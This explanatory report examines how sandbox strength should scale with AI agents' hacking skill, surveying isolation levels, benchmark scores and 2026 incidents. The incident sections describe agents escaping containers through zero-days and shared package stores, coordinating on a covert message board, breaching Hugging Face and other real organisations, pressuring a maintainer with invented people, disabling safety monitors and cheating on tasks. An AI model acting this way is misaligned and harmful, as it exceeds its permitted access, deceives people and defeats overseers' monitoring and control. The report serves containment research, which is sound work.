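# Matching containment strength to an AI agent's offensive cyber capability

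## Sandboxes, software flaws and levels of hacking skill

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and use a network, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run code without access to the rest of the machine or the network beyond it. Sandboxes are mostly software, and software has flaws. Agents have become good at finding such flaws, so an agent in a sandbox may have the skill it needs to escape.

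Offensive cyber capability is how well an agent can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Isolation is the technical separation between the agent's environment and everything else. Containment includes isolation, along with the monitoring and response that keep an agent's effects inside the intended environment. Researchers disagree about how containment should change with capability. Some expect software sandboxes to weaken as capability grows, while others think careful engineering can keep them effective. Others would combine several independent barriers, or would consider an agent's behaviour as well as its capability.

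### Why the sandbox carries the risk

Developers have ordinary reasons to confine even an agent that nobody suspects of bad intent. Agents make mistakes, and text planted in a web page can override their instructions. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if the system around it leaves that action possible. Agents also start with an advantage over human intruders, who must first get code running on the target machine, a step that much of computer security aims to prevent. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that an agent's operator grants this step by design, which leaves only the question of whether the agent can get out.

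Capability tests rely more heavily on the sandbox because testers remove a model's other safeguards. In a public release, these include training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that block suspicious exchanges, and bans on abusive accounts. Testers have to remove them because a refusal would hide the skill being measured. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, disabled the cyber safeguards for its newest published test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Leaving the safeguards on would not prevent much anyway. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had examined.

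The tester takes a model whose refusals have been removed, gives it attack tools and tells it to attack. Isolation then provides most of the protection for other people's computers.

### The ladder of isolation

Programs access hardware through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and network. Their requests to the kernel are called system calls. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), an engineer's guide, Linux has roughly 340 of these calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. An agent's attack surface is all the code and services that it can reach and might exploit, and most rungs of the ladder are ways to shrink it.

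The weakest sandbox in common use is the container. A program in a container has its own view of files, processes and network connections, but it shares a kernel with the host machine and every other container on it. An agent can escape through a single flaw in any part of the kernel it can call, a single flaw in the runtime (the program that starts and manages containers), or a single careless setting.

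An operator can filter the system calls that an agent makes to the kernel. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks 40 to 50 of these calls by default, but about 300 remain and still run in the host's kernel, so that kernel is still the boundary. gVisor goes further and replaces the kernel interface. It handles the agent's calls in a separate program that imitates a kernel and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the real one. To escape, an agent must take over the imitation kernel and then find a second flaw that it can reach through those 70 calls.

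A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor beneath it uses processor features to keep the machine's memory separate from the host's. The virtual machine and the host still share the physical processor, the hypervisor and a program that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. An agent can take over its own kernel completely and still be confined to the virtual machine. To escape, it must also exploit a flaw in one of the shared parts, and shayon.dev describes such flaws as rare and highly prized.

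A micro-VM keeps the same boundary but drops most of the imitated devices, which leaves less code to attack but makes it less convenient to use. Firecracker, a minimal design for running very large numbers of short jobs, leaves out direct access to graphics processors, the chips that much AI work needs. Cloud Hypervisor supports them, along with other features that Firecracker omits. Graphics processors are a worry in any sandbox. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warned in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that their drivers have a complicated attack surface and unavoidably need low-level hardware access.

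The next level above the micro-VM is dedicated hardware, which adds physical separation by giving the agent's environment a computer to itself. An agent that breaks through the hypervisor then reaches a machine that holds nobody else's work. The machine still shares network switches, storage and management systems with the rest of the building, but the agent can get further only if one of those fails. Staff also have to make sure that any changes the agent made to the machine's built-in software are gone before the machine is used again.

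An air gap removes the outside network altogether. The agent can then get out only through people and the things they carry, so a human procedure has to fail, such as the check on a drive that leaves the room. Babcock and colleagues observed that an air gap does not stop the agent from tampering with the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. Also, in many set-ups the sandbox holds only the agent's tools, while the model runs in a data centre elsewhere and sends its commands over a network, so a true air gap would have to enclose the model too.

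In practice, people often choose a level of sandboxing for convenience. Marchand and colleagues report that the largest cloud providers typically use micro-VMs or replacement kernels, while much open-source agent software, and much of what developers run on their own computers, uses standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

### Misconfigurations, known vulnerabilities and zero-days

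Suppose a company runs an agent in a container and keeps a file of passwords on the host. Whoever set up the container mistakenly made the host's whole disk visible inside it. This is a misconfiguration, not a flaw in the code, and an agent with a beginner's skill can find the passwords by looking through the disk.

Someone corrects the setting, but the host's kernel is three months behind on updates, and researchers have published a flaw in it during that time. The host now has a known vulnerability, meaning a public flaw that has not been patched on this machine. The beginner cannot exploit it, but a more skilled agent can work out which kernel version is running, recognise that the published flaw applies, and adapt an attack until it works there.

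The company then installs the update. The software may still contain a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. The agent has to find the flaw alone, in code that specialists have already searched, and build a working attack from scratch. The company did the right thing on all three occasions, but an agent with enough skill could have read the passwords on any of them.

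Defenders can avoid misconfigurations by setting up the sandbox carefully, and they can fix known vulnerabilities by installing updates promptly. They cannot patch a zero-day in advance, so they can only give the agent less code to search for flaws or put another barrier behind the one that might fail.

Nobody can know how many zero-days remain in sandbox software, but disclosed flaws give some idea. Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database and found critical flaws less than two years old in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at. The rate of discovery suggested to them that many more remained undiscovered. A flaw disclosed in January 2024 in runc, the standard container runtime, gave containers access to the host's files, and shayon.dev lists three more runc flaws from 2025. Rashidi treats the 2024 flaw, since patched, as an example of the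 flaws that agent sandboxes inherit when developers build them on ordinary container software.

Marchand and colleagues built 18 container-escape tasks from misconfigurations and documented flaws, and frontier models readily solved the common misconfigurations. The researchers left out zero-days because an open-ended, shifting target would not allow a controlled measurement. A model's score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether it could escape a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox.

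### Egress and the indirect path

Isolating a sandbox from its host doesn't restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. People tend to overlook this half of isolation, according to shayon.dev. Even behind a perfect hypervisor, an agent with an open internet connection can send out every secret it can read or attack a stranger's server. Operators can block all outside access, route traffic through a proxy (an intermediary server that passes requests only to approved addresses), or grant access one destination at a time.

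Cutting an agent off from the internet is the safest choice but often impractical, because agents need software packages and documentation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for access. The institute connected agents to the internet during a cyber evaluation to mirror the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets outside the task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its testing.

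A list of approved addresses can leave an agent an indirect path out, through a service that it is allowed to use. Suppose an agent can reach only an internal store of software packages, which fetches any package it lacks from the internet. The agent can get out if it takes over the store or gets it to relay a request that the store's owner never meant to serve. Neither method requires a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. Every service on the approved list is therefore part of the attack surface, and a micro-VM with a permissive list may well be easier to escape than a plain container with no network access.

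### Skill bands, and where current models stand

AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The table gives the experience bands and task counts from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 tasks from a suite of 96. It also gives the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The expert score comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the approximate scores come from the news site The Decoder.

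| Band | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the set of 70 | Mythos Preview's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | about 95% |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years | 25 | about 85% |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | about 93% |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 73% |

The practitioner score is higher than the apprentice score, probably because AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt on the two upper bands, against 2.5 million on the lower two. The boundaries between bands have also changed. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* defined apprentice skill as under one year of experience, so anyone who uses "apprentice" in a safety rule would need to say which definition applies.

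Models have improved quickly. In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert one. Mythos Preview is also no longer the only model at the top level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The gap between the two models is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's scores in the two publications, so small gaps deserve little weight.

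The top band is "expert", and models are approaching the limit of what the bands can measure. AISI's newest results come from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from end to end. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a weakly defended range with 32 steps, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the range would take a human expert about 20 hours. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

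The same article lists reasons for caution about the result. The range's machines had automated protection, but no security team was responding to alarms, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger defences for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result does not carry over directly to sandboxes, because a Windows company network is a different target from a hypervisor.

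The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system and one in a common browser's script engine. The testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, and a complete attack would have needed another flaw to get through it. The model solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI rates the model "Critical", by which it means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

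According to these figures, the best current models can exploit misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities and can find some zero-days, but they still could not compromise the best-defended software in Irregular's tests. AISI estimates that models with downloadable weights are only 4 to 7 months behind, and anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards.

### Which rise in skill should compel which rise in containment?

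Each step up in isolation reduces speed, costs money or restricts access to tools, so developers need a rule for choosing how much to use. For an agent of measured skill, the rule should specify the least containment that keeps the chance of escape below a level the operator can accept, and where on the skill scale that minimum changes. It would consist of containment tiers, which are fixed sets of requirements that apply from a stated level of risk upward.

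Matching sandboxes to skill levels is difficult because skill levels are defined by years of human experience, while sandboxes differ in what has to fail for an agent to escape. A rating of "practitioner" therefore doesn't show whether an agent could escape a given micro-VM. Success rates are also averages, whereas an escape needs to work only once. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt would have a 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%, chance of escaping at least once in 100 independent attempts. The independence is doubtful, since an agent that cannot find any usable flaw gains little from trying again, but a low score is still less reassuring when an evaluation runs the same agent hundreds of times. Agents' cyber capabilities also improve quickly. AISI's estimate, before Mythos Preview, of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever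 single model is left out. A sandbox that is strong enough for the agent used at the start of a year-long project may therefore be too weak for its successor at the end.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures into three levels. Light containment uses virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest extra cost and is meant for potentially human-level systems. Theory suggests that even a superintelligence could not circumvent heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues left two tasks to future work: analyzing which level a project would need, and setting bounds on how well an AI of a given intelligence can find particular kinds of flaw.

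## The 2026 incidents in which agents got out of test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Anthropic and AISI soon found that agents in their own cyber tests had also attacked real targets. Every side of the containment debate cites these incidents, but their causes differ. OpenAI's agents used zero-days to bypass a block on internet access. Anthropic's agents had an open internet connection that nobody knew about, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

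### How OpenAI confined its agents

OpenAI's August technical report is the fullest account of the Hugging Face case. It gives the company's own version of events, but OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check the main findings, and Hugging Face separately reconstructed events on its side.

Each agent ran in its own container, and separate controls blocked direct access to the internet. The agents got software packages from an internal store running Artifactory, so the store was an indirect path out. Many workloads shared one set of credentials for it.

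Most of the agents involved were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for these runs. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage.

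### Warnings from May to July

The earliest escape attempt that OpenAI describes occurred during a spreadsheet task, not a cyber test. On 8 May an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet to complete, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files that the agent could not reach. The agent tried to make the package store fetch the files, which failed but left a stray file in the store. On 12 May another agent with a missing file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and over time they came to use the store as a message board. They did this with the credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

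By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload, which could read web pages through a controlled cache, used leaked credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't mention any action in response in its account.

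On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a previously unknown flaw in the store and made themselves its administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

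The agents kept control of the store for another week. OpenAI investigated again only after the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders looking into the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.

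OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July. The company had removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the parts of the store that contained the known flaw and limited what agents could ask the store to do. It also reported the flaw to the store's developer, JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The rebuilt store blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses and kept agents off the internet for just under two days. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public web page. The agents had found a separate zero-day in the same product. Later that day they set up a new message board in a form the new restrictions did not block. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the old board and the old route to the internet were available, so the model had already encountered both.

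Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the observation in May and the alert of 27 June among the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The June alert seems the more serious failure, because by then responders had correctly identified the evaluation responsible and roughly what its agents were doing, and could have stopped it. A stronger sandbox would not have corrected their decision to let it continue.

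### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 9 July two agents, working separately, broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machine that hosted those containers. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got out through the package store instead, a service OpenAI had approved. OpenAI's account mentions no hypervisor flaw, so the case is evidence about containers and shared services, and much weaker evidence about virtual machines.

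Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might store material related to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July the agents combined leaked credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

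InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after five datasets containing ExploitGym solutions and left customer data untouched.

The agents launched part of the attack from Modal, a cloud computing company. They took over a container running an application that one of Modal's customers had put online without a login. Modal confirmed to OpenAI that the isolation between that container and the rest of its platform had held. However, the agents may have had little reason to go further, because the container already gave them the machine with an internet connection that they needed.

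### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own anomaly detection and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own investigation began with a different attack, on 19 July, in which agents used a known Linux kernel vulnerability to break out of a package store container and take control of the machine running it. They gained administrator access to a connected cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the store.

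OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets and took over the machine during those five and a half hours. An alert contains an agent only if someone can act on it faster than the agent can work.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the same credentials after its breach, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. This was 55 days after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the store, and a week after the intrusion ended.

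OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company had described a separate case a day earlier, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had paused that model. After the Hugging Face incident, it also shut down the research model, removed the package store from the research environment and began to rebuild its barriers.

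### Why the agents looked for a way out

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. An unsolved task may only be hard, but an agent that has tried every intended route is in much the same position whether the task is hard or impossible.

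The agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This makes sense if they usually tried the intended route first and looked elsewhere after it failed. The pattern creates a problem for testers, who allow long attempts because short ones can underestimate a model's skill.

Training had made the problem worse. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden original and was rewarded for a correct answer. That reward made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed beyond their permitted limits more often as one of the research model's training runs went on.

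This general kind of cheating is common. On 21 July, a week before it discovered its own incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Most cheating does not involve breaking into another company. OpenAI says that its agents usually cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. The Hugging Face case required both agents skilled enough to find zero-days and tasks that gave them a reason to use that skill on the test environment.

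### Anthropic's misconfigured environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems.

All three incidents happened in environments belonging to Irregular, the firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew about the connection.

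Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and when the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company and eventually gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry of Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

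Anthropic says the models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and exploited no complex flaws. They needed no skill to leave the test environment because nothing blocked them. A rule requiring stronger sandboxes for more skilled agents would not have prevented these incidents unless it also required someone to check that the sandbox was closed.

The three incidents also went unnoticed until 24 July, when Anthropic found them a day after it started looking. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had detected nothing. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training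 and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. The four incidents spanned seven runs.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of the simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task.

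Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That is plausible, because the models used internet access that was already available and didn't break through any barrier to get it. But these runs cannot show what Mythos 5 would have done if that access had been blocked, and OpenAI's agents looked for a way around when theirs was.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

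AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the evaluation in which its agents used their permitted internet access against real targets. To compare two cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused harm, though it acknowledges that several came close and that preventing harm in those cases depended on human vigilance.

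By these counts, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This suggests that calculations that treat repeated attempts as independent can underestimate the risk, since agents can build on what earlier ones left behind. OpenAI's message board also let agents do this.

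No agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines. As in the Modal case, this is little evidence that the machines would have held, since the agents already had internet access. The agents' behavior was partly due to a badly configured prompt, which in some runs made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. But some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real targets or real people, since it thought models with alignment training did not need that instruction.

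AISI noticed the agent's unsanctioned activity on 28 July, when its general network security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI responded far faster than OpenAI had in June or July, but the activity had been going on since 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

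### Other cases in 2026

Axios reported in August that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In October, agents reportedly running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

The Gemini agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, a research company studying how agents respond to impossible tasks. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on the Russian technology site andreyex.ru, relays a BleepingComputer report of the incident, so the details are second-hand and deserve some caution. Trajectory Labs asked the agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began looking for administrator credentials and private records on Epoch AI's site. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local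 copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server and reconnected to it. When the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried other routes. Epoch AI noticed the activity but could not independently confirm which model was behind it. The combination of an impossible task and a partial network block closely resembles the OpenAI case.

OpenAI's agents continued to misbehave after the company began strengthening its defences. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 and 6 October two agents disabled or weakened monitoring during ordinary internal coding work. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. None of these agents escaped from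 a sandbox, but the October cases matter for containment because monitoring is supposed to catch an agent when isolation fails.

The table compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents. It lists OpenAI's internal compromise of 19 July separately because the agents used a different kind of opening.

| Case | Isolation in place | Kind of opening | Zero-day needed? | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
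| OpenAI's agents reach the internet and Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Containers, no direct internet access, shared package store | Indirect path through the package store | Yes | Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI found the link on 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents take over internal systems, 19 July | Container around the package store | Known vulnerability in the kernel underneath | Not to leave the container | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day |
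| Anthropic's four cases, the earliest in January | Partner's test environment, meant to be offline | Misconfiguration that left internet access open | No | Anthropic, in its own reviews: three cases on 24 July, the fourth in August |
| AISI's cyber ranges, 25–28 July | Virtual machines with open internet access | None; AISI had granted the access | No | AISI's general security monitoring, 28 July |

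## The case that software sandboxes weaken as hacking skill grows

OpenAI's agents needed zero-days to reach Hugging Face, unlike the agents in the Anthropic and AISI incidents. Epoch AI counts at least three previously unknown flaws in that attack, across the two companies' systems. People who expect software sandboxes to weaken think such cases will become more common, and they reason roughly as follows:

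1. A sandbox is code, or depends on code.
2. Code of that size contains flaws that nobody has found yet.
3. The boundary has held so far mainly because finding such a flaw, and turning it into a working escape, took scarce experts.
4. An agent with expert skill removes the scarcity, since an operator can run as many copies as the budget allows.
5. The same sandbox therefore protects less each year.

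Few security engineers would dispute that sandboxes are code and that the code has flaws. The claim that sandboxes have been protected by a scarcity of skilled attackers is harder to check, because it concerns attacks that never happened. It is plausible, though, because a specialist might need months to find a way through a hypervisor and would be unlikely to use it on a machine that holds nothing of value. An agent told to escape would have no reason to save the flaw for another target. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the claim that agents end this scarcity, arguing that AI can replace skilled attackers and can find and exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of human experts.

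The sandbox weakens only relative to the agent inside it, which becomes more capable while the sandbox's code gets no worse. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months implies that the cyber tasks models can complete become five to eight times longer in a year. However, task length is only a rough guide to whether an agent can escape. The argument also depends on an assumption, often unstated, that attackers find flaws faster than defenders can remove them, even though defenders can use the same agents. Defenders might find nearly all the flaws in a small enough boundary, in which case the conclusion would not follow.

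### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 container-escape tasks. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines; eight concern the engine and runtime that start and run each container; and six concern the host's kernel. The researchers planted a known weakness in each task and wrote a solution to confirm that the task could be solved. One expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by estimating how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. Two more experts then rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed.

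To test escapes safely, the researchers nested one sandbox in another. Each container ran inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, held a secret line of text, so an agent that could read the line had escaped the container but not the virtual machine. The agent knew it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness was present. It had a command line but no web search tool, and nobody monitored it or tried to stop it.

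Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 90 runs per model, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16%.

Within two months of publication, the researchers had to add a section on newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once in five runs, with an average success rate of 0.84.

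| Level | Kind of weakness | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obvious misconfigurations | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Well-known weaknesses that take little searching | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Weaknesses that need specific knowledge or several steps | 7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Complex flaws that need research | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
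| 5 | Kernel or runtime flaws that need deep understanding | 3 | 0 | 0 (0.14 in the full results) | 0.87 |
| All | | 18 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The last column reflects the token budget as well as the model, because the researchers raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run for the newer models, 40 times the original budget. But other new models with the same budget scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and none solved a level 4 task. Mythos Preview might have scored even higher if its actions had not crashed the sandbox, which happened in all 14 of its failed runs. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would draw attention and end the attempt.

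The paper gives three different overall success rates for Opus 4.5: 0.49 in the main results, 0.52 in the full results and 56% in the update. The two lower figures probably differ because some runs ended in errors, which one figure counts as failures and the other excludes. The update doesn't explain the 56%. The full results also show two successes at level 5, where the main text reports none. The jump to Mythos Preview is far larger than these differences, but if a containment tier began at a success rate of, say, 50%, Opus 4.5 would fall below it on the main results figure and above it on the other two.

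Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many of the original runs cost only about $1. An operator who gives an agent a larger budget therefore makes an escape more likely without changing the model, and a rating from a short test may not hold in a long project. The trend averages over very different flaws, and an agent may be unable to exploit a particular flaw until its budget passes some threshold, so Marchand and colleagues warn against treating failure at a small budget as proof of safety. On the harder tasks, the newer models' success rates levelled off in the longest runs, but the crashes make it difficult to tell whether the models had reached the limit of their skill.

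Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 0.27, well below the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failed runs it stopped before its budget ran out, often after asking for authorisation or stating that the task was against policy. Its score therefore partly measures willingness, and a developer who relied on it could underestimate what the same model would do if trained to be more persistent.

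### What the benchmark leaves open

Because the researchers planted only known weaknesses, SandboxEscapeBench does not show whether agents can find zero-days. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the first round of tests revealed no new flaws and that AISI keeps a private set of tasks.

The documented flaws date from 2014 to 2024, so the models may have seen explanations of them in training. The experts estimated that even the hardest tasks would take a specialist only one to two hours. Searching for an unknown flaw in a hypervisor might take months, so a perfect score on these tasks would be weak evidence that a model could find one.

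The researchers also ran a version in which they told the agent which weakness a task contained. This hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, so finding the weakness had evidently been much of the difficulty for that model. An agent looking for a zero-day gets no such hint and has no published account to recall. GPT-5 gained little from the hint at larger budgets, so the relative difficulty of finding and exploiting a weakness differs from model to model.

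*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox designs, notes that SandboxEscapeBench covers only Docker-style containers and that no equivalent test of agents exists yet for the stronger isolation of gVisor, Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. The evidence on virtual machines comes from individual trials instead. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 trial in which the security firm told an agent to escape. The agent got out of an ordinary virtual machine but did not get out of a purpose-built micro-VM in the time allowed. Schneier (2026), a respected security writer, says of ordinary virtual machines in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that "It won't work," but his post reports no new experiment.

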